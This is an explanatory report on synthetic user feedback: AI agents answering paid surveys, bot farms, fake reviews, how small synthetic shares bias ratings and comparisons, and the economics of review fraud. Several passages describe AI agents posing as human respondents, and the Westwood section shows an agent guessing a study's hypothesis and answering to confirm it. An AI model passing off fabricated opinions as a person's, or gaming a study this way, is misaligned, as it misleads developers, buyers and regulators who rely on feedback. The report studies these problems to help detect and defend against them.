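# Synthetic user feedback and how it distorts judgments of AI products and safety tools

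## What is synthetic user feedback, and who relies on user feedback?

Synthetic user feedback is a review, rating, vote, survey answer or complaint that comes wholly or mainly from an AI model but is presented as a person's own. Developers, buyers and regulators judge products partly by what users say about them, and this includes AI products and safety tools, such as the filters that keep a chatbot from answering dangerous requests. AI models can now write this feedback cheaply and in large amounts, both for sellers who want better ratings and for paid survey-takers who want to save effort.

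*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) points out that an AI agent can answer a survey about a shampoo fluently and at length although it has never used the shampoo. The person who launched the agent is typically a survey participant who hopes to earn a few dollars with less work. Nobody wants to mislead the manufacturer, but the manufacturer still receives an opinion based on no experience of the product, and the wording of the answer may not reveal this.

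A large language model is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools and act on its surroundings, for example by clicking through web pages, to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. Both definitions follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Sending an agent to take a survey requires no programming. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions of fewer than 150 words for three commercial agents (ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus), and all three completed questionnaires. Their tests detected these agents, but researchers disagree about how many others are answering surveys on these platforms.

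### The channels and the decisions they feed

Buyers use reviews and star ratings, often in condensed form, to choose products. *Fake reviews* (2025), from the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists overall ratings, summaries, review counts and rankings as information that lets consumers compare products quickly. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warn that shoppers might see only the star rating and never look at the individual reviews. App stores and online shops also sort their listings partly by these figures, so a rating can affect which products a buyer sees. Tchernichovski and Jacoby describe how feedback circulates continuously among buyers, sellers and recommendation algorithms on Amazon, eBay, Spotify and Airbnb. A false rating on such a platform can therefore change who buys the product next, and so who can later rate it honestly.

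Product teams use surveys to fit goods to local customers. Tchernichovski and Jacoby add that policymakers, public health officials, charities and city planners use them to track shifts in vaccine hesitancy, housing stress or demand for infrastructure. Many of these surveys draw on an online panel, a pool of people whom a company pays to answer questionnaires or do small tasks. Panels depend on this payment, but it is also why a member might hand the task to an AI agent.

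Two other sources of feedback are specific to AI. On public comparison sites, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a leaderboard, which customers and developers consult to see which model is ahead. Developers also collect judgments through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in their own products, and from workers they pay to compare answers.

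All of these votes and clicks are preference data, which show which of two AI answers a person preferred or whether the person liked an answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle, sees two answers side by side, and picks the left one. The record consists of the question, the two answers and the choice. A developer can use many such records to compare models, or to train one through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as a technique that refines a model by using people's evaluations or preferences as its reward signal. The training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that people chose. False preference data can therefore change the product itself as well as its reputation. They are also harder to inspect than a false review, because a click has no wording to check for signs that a machine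 produced it.

Bug reports and complaints are the last kind of feedback a product receives, and they may matter most for safety. Companies and governments gather and analyse user feedback after release to find faults that testing missed, as part of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-deployment monitoring. Developers use complaints to decide what to repair first, and regulators may use them to decide whom to investigate. Complaints can also lead developers to make a safety tool worse. A filter that blocks dangerous requests will sometimes block harmless ones, and a developer who hears about this often enough has a reason to loosen the filter. If a model wrote most of those complaints, the developer could weaken the filter in response to a problem that few users reported.

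### Assisted, delegated and fabricated answers

AI's role in an answer can vary widely. An AI-assisted response comes from a real person who used a language model to word or fill in part of it, such as someone who answers a survey in a second language and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar. A delegated response is one that an AI agent completes on behalf of a real, enrolled person. A fabricated respondent is an account with no real person behind it, and a model writes its answers.

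The essay *Who Answered This Survey?* illustrates the last two. In one scene, a store manager opens a survey that pays $2.50 after a long shift. He answers the first questions himself, but when one asks him to describe the most important problem facing America, he has the agent in his browser do the rest. In the other, a bot farm sets up a hundred survey accounts. One real person takes the survey while software records her pauses, hover patterns and clicks, and the operator then replays the recording with small variations for the other accounts. According to the essay, an engineer checking the data might flag the store manager and miss the bot farm.

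Delegated answers and bot farms affect a count of opinions differently. The store manager is a real panel member, and a researcher could in principle ask him the question again. His delegated answer replaces one real opinion with a machine's. The bot farm adds opinions that belong to nobody, as many as its operator's accounts and running costs allow. Delegation can also scale to some extent, since one person can send agents into several studies at once.

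*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) places assistance and delegation on a continuum with no clear cutoff. For example, an agent may complete a whole questionnaire but return control to its owner for the few seconds it takes to pass a test meant to stop bots. Some answers are clearly AI-written, such as one from the researchers' pilot study that contained the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Sparing or occasional help is much harder to detect from the answer alone.

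Assistance can also be harmful. Rilla and colleagues warn that answers written with a model's help vary less than unaided ones and lean towards the patterns that dominate the model's training data, often those of rich Western countries. Customers with quite different complaints might then appear to share one complaint, phrased in the same way.

Published work classifies AI contamination in online research in several ways. Rilla and colleagues distinguish partial mediation, full delegation and spillover. Their first category corresponds to AI-assisted responses. Their second covers both tired panel members and third parties who run agents at scale, so fabricated respondents have no separate category. WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a university guide for researchers, more simply separates agents that impersonate respondents from participants who use a model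 as an assistant. *Who Answered This Survey?* classifies responses by whether a real person is present, and *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* similarly mentions both individual participants and survey completion as a business model. For product feedback, the presence of a person seems the more useful distinction, because it determines whether there is a customer to ask at all.

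Spillover differs from the rest of the set because it can occur even when no AI helped produce the answer. Rilla and colleagues use the word for changes in people's behaviour that come from expecting, or being used to, language models. A participant who suspects that the other player in a game is a bot may cooperate less. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it, or may deliberately avoid doing so. As AI use becomes normal, participants may come to see AI help as acceptable even where the instructions forbid it. Feedback of this kind is still a person's own, so it falls outside the definition of synthetic feedback, but it makes human answers a less steady baseline for comparison.

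*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* uses the same three pathways and ranks settings by risk. Writing-heavy tasks carry the highest risk, browser-based cognitive experiments are an emerging weak point, and supervised or identity-checked studies carry less risk. The paper also raises the question of when AI help should count as part of how people normally respond rather than as contamination. The answer depends on what a study is meant to measure. If a model tidied customers' sentences, a company could still count refused refunds with little loss of accuracy, but it might lose much of the evidence of how angry those customers were.

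### Machine-written and fake are different properties

A review is fake if it misstates who wrote it or whether the writer used the product. A person can write a fake review as easily as an AI can, and a review written by AI is not necessarily fake.

| | Real experience behind the review | No real experience behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the words | A customer types out how the kettle performed | A paid stranger praises the kettle by hand |
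| A model wrote the words | A customer gives a model true notes and posts the polished text | A bot praises the kettle under an invented name |

Regulators in Britain and the United States classify reviews by the columns of this table, not its rows. The CMA defines a fake review as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) covers reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. The CMA's examples include bot-generated reviews that look like the work of individual consumers. In one of the FTC's examples, which involves no machine, a company hires a genuine customer who then posts fifty reviews of the same item, each under a different name.

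The two regulators differ on insincere praise. The CMA counts a review as fake if it says a product met expectations when it did not. FTC staff say the American rule does not cover a reviewer who claims to like a product but dislikes it, because the rule concerns what happened when the reviewer used the product, not the reviewer's opinion of it. Payment alone does not make a review fake in either country, although hiding the payment can break other rules.

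Review sites disagree about the lower left cell, where a model words a true experience. Spokespeople for Amazon and Trustpilot said they would allow AI-assisted reviews that reflect a customer's genuine experience, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*. Yelp's guidelines are stricter and require reviewers to write their own text. There is a practical argument for this rule, since a site cannot easily tell whether the notes given to the model were true. The model may also embellish. If the customer writes only "good kettle, boils fast" and the model adds a month of daily use that never happened, the review belongs in the right-hand column even though the customer is real.

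Survey research offers a good example of the upper right cell, which is easy to forget now that attention has turned to AI. For years researchers blamed bots for nonsensical answers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Leib Litman, a psychologist who co-founded the survey company CloudResearch, suspected that people were responsible. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* recounts how his team studied accounts with a record of poor data between 2018 and 2023. They showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which is called a brinjal in India. Of the problematic respondents, 96% gave the Indian name. The team then invited suspected bots to video interviews and met people who were taking surveys from abroad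 for the money, many of whom spoke little English.

Such answers can do as much damage as machine-generated ones. In 2020 a study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that Americans were drinking bleach to ward off COVID-19, and attempts to replicate it found serious problems with the quality of the data. A detector of AI-written text would not have helped, because people gave the answers.

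### Openly simulated respondents

Some researchers deliberately and openly use language models to answer surveys. Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "silicon samples" for this in 2023, as *Who Answered This Survey?* explains. The researcher writes a short backstory for an imaginary person, with details such as age, sex and income, and asks the model to answer as that person would. Repeating this with many backstories produces a simulated sample. Using GPT-3, an early language model, Argyle and colleagues roughly reproduced the spread of opinion within population groups.

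Later work by Bisbee and colleagues (2024) showed that simulated answers vary too little and that the relationships between them are often wrong. An analyst who used them to estimate how strongly income predicts support for a policy, for example, would often get a different result than with real survey data. The essay concludes that silicon samples can help to pilot a questionnaire but are far from a substitute for human respondents.

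Silicon samples, and the simulated users that developers test a product with before release, are not synthetic feedback as long as their makers label them. A reader who knows that a model wrote the answers can discount them. But if a vendor presents the same file to a client as the views of 500 customers, every row counts as a fabricated respondent's answer, even though the text is unchanged.

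## How far can a small share of synthetic answers move a result?

When real and synthetic ratings sit in the same pool, a site publishes one average for both. Write ε for the contamination share, the fraction of the pool that is synthetic. Let μ be the mean of the genuine ratings and ν the mean of the synthetic ones. Then

observed mean = (1 − ε)μ + εν

bias = observed mean − μ = ε(ν − μ)

The error in an average depends on what share of the answers are synthetic and how much they differ from the genuine ones. Suppose real users give a chatbot 3.8 stars on average, but 5% of its ratings are synthetic and all of those are five stars. The site shows 0.95 × 3.8 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.86 stars, which is 0.06 too high.

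Zhang and colleagues found a much larger shift when they asked survey-takers how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating among 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk respondents was 2.33, and 41 of them had failed at least one test for AI. Without those 41, the average fell to 1.22, fairly close to the 0.86 that people gave in person. This implies that the flagged respondents averaged about 3.9. The shift is close to a worst case, since the contamination share was very high and AI users could be expected to disagree with other people on this question. Some of the flagged respondents may also have been people who pasted in text against the rules.

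Synthetic answers can shift a percentage by no more than their share of the sample, so 5% of the answers can move it by at most five points. An error of that size matters far more when almost nobody holds a view than when half the public does. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* describes an online poll in which 20% of respondents under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a random sample the same question and got 3%. If false answers explain the whole gap, they made up at least 17.5% of the responses from that age group, and more if some of them disagreed with the statement. A small share of synthetic answers can also distort reports of rare faults in a safety tool. If 1% of real users say that a filter blocked a harmless request, and synthetic answers that all report this problem make up 2% of the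 pool, the measured rate is almost 3%.

Someone who sees only the 3.86-star average cannot calculate the genuine mean without knowing ν, but can put bounds on that mean. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), Horowitz and Manski showed in 1995 that the genuine mean can be bounded whenever the contamination share is below 100%. If at most 5% of the ratings are synthetic, the genuine mean lies between 3.80, if the full 5% are five-star ratings, and 4.01, if the full 5% are one-star ratings.

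### How many fake answers a target requires

A seller is more likely to start from a target than from a percentage. If a product has n genuine ratings with mean μ, and the seller adds k ratings with score s, the new mean is (nμ + ks)/(n + k). Setting this equal to the target t and solving for k gives

k = n(t − μ)/(s − t)

A product with 200 ratings averaging 3.8 stars needs 200 × 0.2/1 = 40 more five-star ratings to reach 4.0, which is a sixth of the enlarged pool. The number needed rises steeply as the target approaches five stars, and reaching 4.5 takes 280. A competitor who wants to lower the same product's average from 3.8 to 3.6 needs only 16 one-star ratings, because one star is much further from the average than five stars.

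The number of synthetic ratings needed also grows with n, so the average rating of a popular product is harder to move. The 40 ratings that lift the average of a product with 200 reviews by 0.2 stars would lift that of one with 2,000 reviews by only about 0.02. New products and niche safety tools with a few dozen reviews are the easiest targets.

Even fewer false answers can reverse a close contest. In a two-way poll of 1,500 people, a two-point lead is 30 people, 765 to 735. Adding 31 answers for the trailing side reverses it, and those answers make up only 2% of the enlarged sample. The sampling error on the lead is about five points either way, so a careful pollster would have called this race a tie anyway, but headlines often report who is ahead. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, arrived at similarly small numbers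 for real election polls, although Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this line of work has not demonstrated an effect on real panels. Public votes between AI models raise a related problem, because models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard can be just as close.

### Why more data does not help

Every average has some sampling error, because a different set of customers would have given slightly different ratings. This error is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number, so it shrinks as more ratings come in. Collecting more ratings does not reduce the bias from synthetic ones if their share stays the same. The table continues the example of 5% synthetic five-star ratings, with a standard deviation of 1.2 stars. Its last column gives the number of honest ratings whose average would be equally accurate,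 counting both sampling error and bias.

| Ratings collected | Sampling error | Bias | Equally accurate honest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.06 | 286 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.06 | 385 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 398 |

Values in the last column can't exceed 400, the square of 1.2/0.06. The column is based on an idea from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes as a bias-aware effective sample size, or the size of a perfectly representative random sample with the same mean squared error.

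More data also make the wrong answer look more certain. With 1,000 ratings, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.79 to 3.93, which includes the true value of 3.8. With 10,000, it runs from 3.84 to 3.88 and excludes the true value. Meng called this the Big Data Paradox. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the general rule for polls that, when the defect in the sample stays constant, the ratio of the error to the reported uncertainty grows with the square root of the sample size.

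The best-known example comes from surveys about vaccination, not AI. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that two very large surveys, one run through Facebook, overestimated COVID-19 vaccination by more than ten percentage points. The people who answered differed from those who did not, and a larger sample could not correct for that. A poll with about 1,000 responses per wave made more effort to prevent this kind of bias. A larger sample does not correct for synthetic answers either. If 5% of ratings are synthetic, a company with a million ratings is no better protected than one with ten thousand.

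### Comparisons between two versions

Developers often care less about the level of a rating than about whether a new version beats the old one. They assign users at random to the two versions and compare the averages. If a share ε of the answers in both groups is synthetic, the measured difference is

measured effect = (1 − ε) × genuine effect + ε × synthetic effect

where the synthetic effect is the difference between the versions in the synthetic answers alone. An agent that fills in the form without looking at the product gives both versions the same score on average, so its effect is zero and the measured difference shrinks by the factor (1 − ε). With 10% contamination, a genuine improvement of 0.30 stars shows up as 0.27. The direction is still right, but the developer needs about 23% more answers to detect the smaller effect with the same reliability. A small but real improvement to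 a safety tool might not get noticed.

Agents that work out what the researcher hopes to find do the opposite. Westwood tested this by giving a survey-taking agent an established political science experiment that asks some respondents about a US strike on a democracy and others about a strike on a non-democracy. The agent guessed the direction of the hypothesis in more than 84% of trials. Its simulated respondents supported the strike 57% of the time for the non-democracy and 23% for the democracy, a gap of 34 points. In an earlier replication with human respondents, the figures were 50% and 41%, a gap of nine. By the formula, a sample with 10% such agents would show a gap of 11.5 points, more than a quarter too large. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent exceeded the human result by only about three points, so the size of the problem varies a lot with how easy the hypothesis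 is to guess.

Inflation is probably the more dangerous of the two errors, because it can produce an effect where none exists. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reviews replications in which language models showed larger effects than people did, and significant results where the original studies had found none. A questionnaire that introduces one version as "our new, safer assistant" gives an agent an obvious hint about which version to favour, and the developer who wrote it has little reason to doubt a favourable result.

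The calculation changes again if the groups have different shares of synthetic ratings. Suppose real users would rate both versions 3.8 stars on average, but 5% of the new version's ratings are synthetic fives and the old version has none. The new version then appears 0.06 stars better. Random assignment mostly prevents this imbalance, but comparisons between rival products in a shop don't have random assignment.

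When the suspicious answers are delegated responses, deleting them does not fully solve the problem either, because the views of the real customers behind them are then missing. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) restates bounds for this case, also from Horowitz and Manski. Suppose a developer discards 5% of the answers in each group, and 62% of the remaining users like the new version while 58% like the old one. If every missing user in the new version's group disliked it and every missing user in the old version's group liked it, the new version is 1.2 points worse. In the opposite case it is 8.8 points better. The truth is probably near the middle of this range, but without assumptions about the missing customers the developer cannot be sure which version people prefer.

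### Why many answers from one model count for few

A hundred answers from one model are not a hundred opinions. Pollsters know a similar problem from interviewing several members of one household, who tend to think alike. They measure it with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers in the cluster and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the cluster's average is this many times larger than it would be for independent answers, so m answers carry only as much information as m divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect for 100 answers is 10.9, and they are worth about nine independent ones. A thousand answers are worth just under ten, and no number of answers can be worth more than ten.

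A small group of correlated ratings can make the overall average much less precise. If 100 of 1,000 ratings come from one model, with a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between them, and the rest are independent, the variance of the average is about twice what the standard formula gives. The pool is then only as precise as about 500 independent ratings. An analyst who treats every row as a separate person will report error margins that are too narrow.

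Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same errors. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen models to predict the results of 961 survey questions. They counted a model as worth r respondents if it was as accurate on average as r randomly chosen people. Single models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. All sixteen together were worth 25, but would have been worth 207 if their errors had been independent. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. These models predicted percentages openly rather than posing as customers, but agents built on them would probably share many of the same errors.

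Synthetic answers can create a false trend in satisfaction scores. If 10% of a panel's answers come from agents running on one model, and an update raises that model's average rating from 3.5 to 4.5 stars, the panel's average rises by 0.1 stars even though no customer has changed their mind.

### When contamination does little harm

If ν is close to μ, the bias is close to zero whatever the contamination share. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) found both harmless and harmful cases within the same surveys. Researchers removed respondents who, for example, took the survey more than once or approved of everything. Removing these respondents, who made up 7% of a crowdsourced sample, lowered President Trump's approval rating in that sample from 35% to 31%. In two of the three online panels, removing such respondents did not change the result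 for which party people trusted more with the economy. The bogus respondents tended to give positive answers, and that question had no positive answer to choose.

An agent that answers in good faith for a tired panel member is much less harmful than one told to praise a product. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six models with real survey data from 12 countries and found an average error of about 20 percentage points. If 5% of the answers are synthetic, an error of that size moves the result by about one point.

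Comparisons can also stay roughly accurate when ε and ν are the same in every group, because the shared error cancels and the difference between groups shrinks only slightly. But the error often doesn't cancel completely. In Zerhoudi's data, 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six models, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country. Comparing two countries removes the part that is the same in every country, but the average error fell only to about 17 points.

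Two biases can also cancel out by luck, and cleaning the data then makes the result worse if it removes only one of them. For *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) surveyed 11,114 Americans just after the 2024 presidential election. The raw sample showed a tie between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, close to Trump's actual two-point win. Screening out respondents who claimed impossible things, such as a visit to the International Space Station, put Harris three points ahead, and a commercial screening service put her six ahead. The genuine respondents leaned towards Harris, but the raw sample hid this because the bogus ones mostly claimed to have voted for the winner. Mercer classed only 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated, so the result mainly concerns dishonest respondents in general.

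A small share of synthetic answers can create a correlation between two questions while barely changing their averages. *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* notes that random answers weaken the correlations between questions, while identical answers to every question strengthen them. Language models' answers seem to strengthen them too, since *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that their answers to related questions agree with each other more than people's do. Suppose users rate, on five-point scales, how often a filter blocks harmless requests and how likely they are to cancel. Answers to each question have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and the two are uncorrelated. If 5% of the pool consists of synthetic answers with a 5 on both questions, the averages rise by only 0.15, but a correlation of about 0.24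 appears, and the developer may conclude that the filter is driving customers away.

Synthetic answers may distort written comments more than scores. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) compared the results of four real surveys before and after its researchers removed suspicious answers by hand. The qualitative findings changed more than the numerical ones, particularly in the context and supporting evidence that the answers supplied. A product team that reads comments to learn why users are unhappy could therefore be misled even when its satisfaction score is about right.

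## Why do sellers pay for fake reviews, and what does cheap AI text change?

The product with 200 ratings and a 3.8-star average needs 40 fake five-star ratings to reach 4.0. Its seller gains by buying them if the extra profit is larger than their cost, including the risk of getting caught:

expected profit = G − k(w + a + b) − qL

Here G is the extra profit from the higher rating, and k is the number of fake reviews. Each review costs w for the words, a for the account that posts it and b for the purchase that some sites require. The last term is the expected penalty, which is the seller's probability q of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss L.

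AI reduces w, the cost of writing a review, to almost nothing. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) reports that in July 2024 OpenAI charged programmers $0.0006 per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of output from its small model GPT-4o mini. The average review on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses, has 33 words, or roughly 45 tokens. A dollar paid for about 37,000 reviews, not counting the similarly small cost of the instructions.

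The other costs do not change. The table compares an open site, where anyone with an account can post reviews, with a marketplace that accepts them only from buyers. Its figures are invented for illustration.

| Cost per fake review (illustrative) | Purchase required | No purchase required |
|---|---|---|
| Words, written by hand | $2 | $2 |
| Account | $3 | $1 |
| Purchase, refund and reviewer's fee | $20 | $0 |
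| Total, written by hand | $25 | $3 |
| Total, written by AI | $23 | $1 |

AI saves the seller $80 on 40 reviews in both cases. On the marketplace, that is 8% of the total cost, so a $1,000 budget buys 43 reviews instead of 40. On the open site, it is two thirds of the total cost, so a $120 budget buys 120 reviews instead of 40. Free apps, including many chatbots, are closer to the open site because there is no purchase to pay for.

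The expected penalty can easily outweigh this saving. A 2% risk of losing $10,000 adds $200 to the seller's expected cost, whether a person or an AI writes the reviews. Cheap text should therefore matter most to people with little to lose, such as a rival posting from anonymous accounts. At the table's prices, the 16 one-star reviews needed to bring the same product down to 3.6 stars cost $48 by hand and $16 with AI.

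### What a higher rating is worth

Some of the best evidence on how much sellers gain from higher ratings comes from restaurants. For *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), the economist Michael Luca matched the Yelp ratings of Seattle restaurants with the revenue they had reported to the state. Good food raises both ratings and revenue, so Luca isolated the effect of ratings by using Yelp's practice of rounding averages to the nearest half star. A restaurant averaging 3.24 stars displayed three stars and one averaging 3.26 displayed three and a half, although their customers liked them about equally. By comparing restaurants on either side of such thresholds, Luca estimated that an extra star raises revenue by 5% to 9%. The effect came from independent restaurants, not from chains, which diners already know.

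Rounding could make a single review very valuable. If a restaurant has 50 reviews averaging 3.24 stars, one more five-star review lifts the average to 3.27 and the displayed rating from 3 to 3.5 stars. On Luca's estimate, that extra half star is worth 2.5% to 4.5% of revenue, or $25,000 to $45,000 a year for a restaurant that takes in a million dollars. In *Learning from the Crowd*, Anderson and Magruder (2012) used the same rounding to study reservations in San Francisco and found that an extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often.

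Fake reviews can capture some of this value because readers tend to believe what they read. In five experiments run between 2018 and 2023, participants who sorted reviews into real and fake leaned towards calling them real, which psychologists call truth bias (University of South Florida, 2025). However, Luca also found that diners responded more strongly to a rating when it rested on many reviews, or on reviewers whom Yelp had certified as "elite". An established account is therefore more useful than a new one to someone faking reviews, and a language model cannot supply an established account.

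### Which businesses cheat

Researchers can rarely see who wrote a fake review. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) got around this by comparing hotel reviews on two travel sites. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia took reviews only from people who had booked through it. The cost of posting a review, b in the formula, was therefore zero on TripAdvisor and the price of a room on Expedia. A hotel's real quality should affect its reviews on both sites.

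The two sites also attract different travellers, so a gap between them proves little by itself. The researchers therefore asked whether the gap was wider for hotels with more reason to cheat. They expected independent hotels whose owners have just one property to have the strongest motive. An owner with many branded hotels gains less from one hotel's rating, and a scandal at that hotel could hurt the others.

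Independent hotels had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia. Their neighbours had more one- and two-star reviews there, which suggests that some owners faked bad reviews of competitors as well as good reviews of their own hotels. An independent hotel with a small owner was estimated to have about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had around 120 TripAdvisor reviews, so the effect was modest but probably large enough to change some hotels' rankings.

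Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, reached similar conclusions about restaurants in Boston. They used the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out, roughly 16% of the total, to estimate fraud. Restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains were less likely to. Restaurants that faced more competition received more negative fake reviews. Because a filter can remove genuine reviews and miss fake ones, they also examined businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews.

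These results fit the formula, because a restaurant with few reviews needs only a small k to move its average, and an independent restaurant gains more from each extra star. The results also show that the price of writing reviews did not stop people from cheating before AI. Some owners hired companies to post reviews in bulk, as Wang reported in The Harvard Crimson, but others asked friends and relatives to praise them and criticise their competitors.

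### How the market works

On Amazon, much of the trade in fake reviews depends on real purchases. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022), which INFORMS summarises in *Study Examines the Impact of Fake Online Reviews on Sales*, followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The recruit buys the product at full price and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the money outside Amazon. For about 15% of the products, sellers also offered a commission, which averaged a little over $6.

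This arrangement is expensive, but it gets around the purchase requirement. The account, payment and delivery are all real, so Amazon labels the review a verified purchase. Amazon deleted about half of the reviews on these products, but it took more than 100 days on average, and by then the sellers had already benefited from a higher rating. A language model can save the recruit a few minutes of writing, but the seller still has to give away the product.

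*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, an advocacy group, describes this market in Canada. Sellers still recruit reviewers on Facebook by offering free products or commissions. Specialised websites also act as brokers, coordinating people or bots, and have learned to evade the platforms' checks. The buyers include overseas Amazon vendors with cheap goods and Canadian professional practices that pay for positive Google reviews. A Google review needs no purchase, so AI text cuts a broker's costs proportionally more there than on Amazon.

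Osborne also questions whether the platforms want to end the trade. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, though it has made no finding against the company. Inflated ratings may increase sales and the fees a marketplace earns on them, but they may also drive away shoppers who stop trusting the ratings.

Fake criticism can make money through ransom demands. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in November that restaurants in the city were being hit with bogus Google reviews and ransom demands. The owner of one restaurant, Provenance, said he had not paid. Google removed 11 of its reviews in a weekend and its rating rose slightly to 4.3, but other owners were still waiting. They had to disprove each review themselves.

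Prices for fake reviews are hard to find. Lemon Web's *When Fake Reviews Become a Weapon*, a company blog post, cites a New York Times interview with a man who sold 20 reviews, positive or negative, for $100. He denied that this was extortion and said he gave businesses "the chance to pay before the reviews went live". This is one seller's claim, but if a model wrote the reviews, the text would account for very little of the $5 price of each. The customer is mostly paying for accounts, the seller's profit and someone else to take the risk.

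Attacks can also backfire. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) found in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* that fake negative reviews on Apple's App Store pushed the targeted apps higher up the charts. An attacker who looks only at the star rating could therefore help a competitor without noticing.

### The cost of getting caught

Yelp places a prominent "Consumer Alert" on the page of a business it suspects of manipulating reviews, and usually leaves it there for about 90 days. Yi Cao, an accounting professor at George Mason University, studied what happens after an alert. The study suggests that businesses that use fake praise can damage their reputation and lose consumers' trust, according to Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026). Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, found that consumers penalise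 businesses with these alerts but think better of the platform, which gives the platform a reason to expose businesses that cheat.

These studies measure L, the loss after public exposure. They do not show that buying fake reviews loses money on average, because a business that Yelp never catches gets no banner. Retail Brew's *Yelp names and shames with crackdown on fake reviews* (2023) reports that Yelp had issued just over 4,900 alerts between 2012 and October 2023, or about 450 a year across the whole site. The risk of exposure for any one business that buys fake reviews may therefore well be low.

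When the risk of exposure is low, only a very large loss will deter sellers. Suppose the 40 reviews bring in $1,500 of extra profit and cost $40 on the open site. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the loss must exceed $73,000 before the seller is better off staying honest. If the chance is 20%, the loss need only exceed $7,300. Fines add to the loss, but enforcing them also depends on finding the cheats.

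AI text might raise or lower this risk. Cao told Scripps News that Yelp relies substantially on reports from consumers and business owners, and that it reportedly also uses an algorithm to screen for AI-generated language. These checks could make careless buyers of AI text easier to catch, though AI text could also help careful buyers avoid the copied phrases that used to give fake reviews away. In either case, the banner goes on the page of the business that receives the praise, so someone who posts one-star reviews of a rival doesn't risk a banner on their own page.

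### Reviews after new model releases

If the price of text had been holding sellers back, fake reviews should increase whenever that price falls. Lerman and colleagues tested this with 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. They compared the seven days before and the seven days after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices or released a model. Some reviews are verified, meaning that Trustpilot can link them to a confirmed transaction or experience. The researchers assumed that fakes are much more common among unverified reviews. They measured how much unverified reviews changed relative to verified reviews of the same companies, which should remove the effect of anything that influences both kinds.

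Unverified reviews became slightly more negative after these dates. The share of one-star ratings rose by 0.34 percentage points, the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points, and the average fell by 0.017 stars. One extra one-star review for every 100 to 160 unverified reviews would lower the average by about that much. Verified reviews hardly changed. The shift was clearest three to five days after the event, and there were also signs that companies more often received 20 to 99 reviews in a single day.

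Almost all of the effect came from new models. Price cuts alone had little measurable effect, which makes sense because a dollar already bought about 11,000 average-length reviews at OpenAI's March 2023 price. Only one price cut, on 1 March 2023, was followed by a clear drop in ratings. It coincided with OpenAI first giving outside programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT, so this drop too may reflect new capability more than price. Better models may need less checking by hand and write more believable complaints, which could matter more than the price of text.

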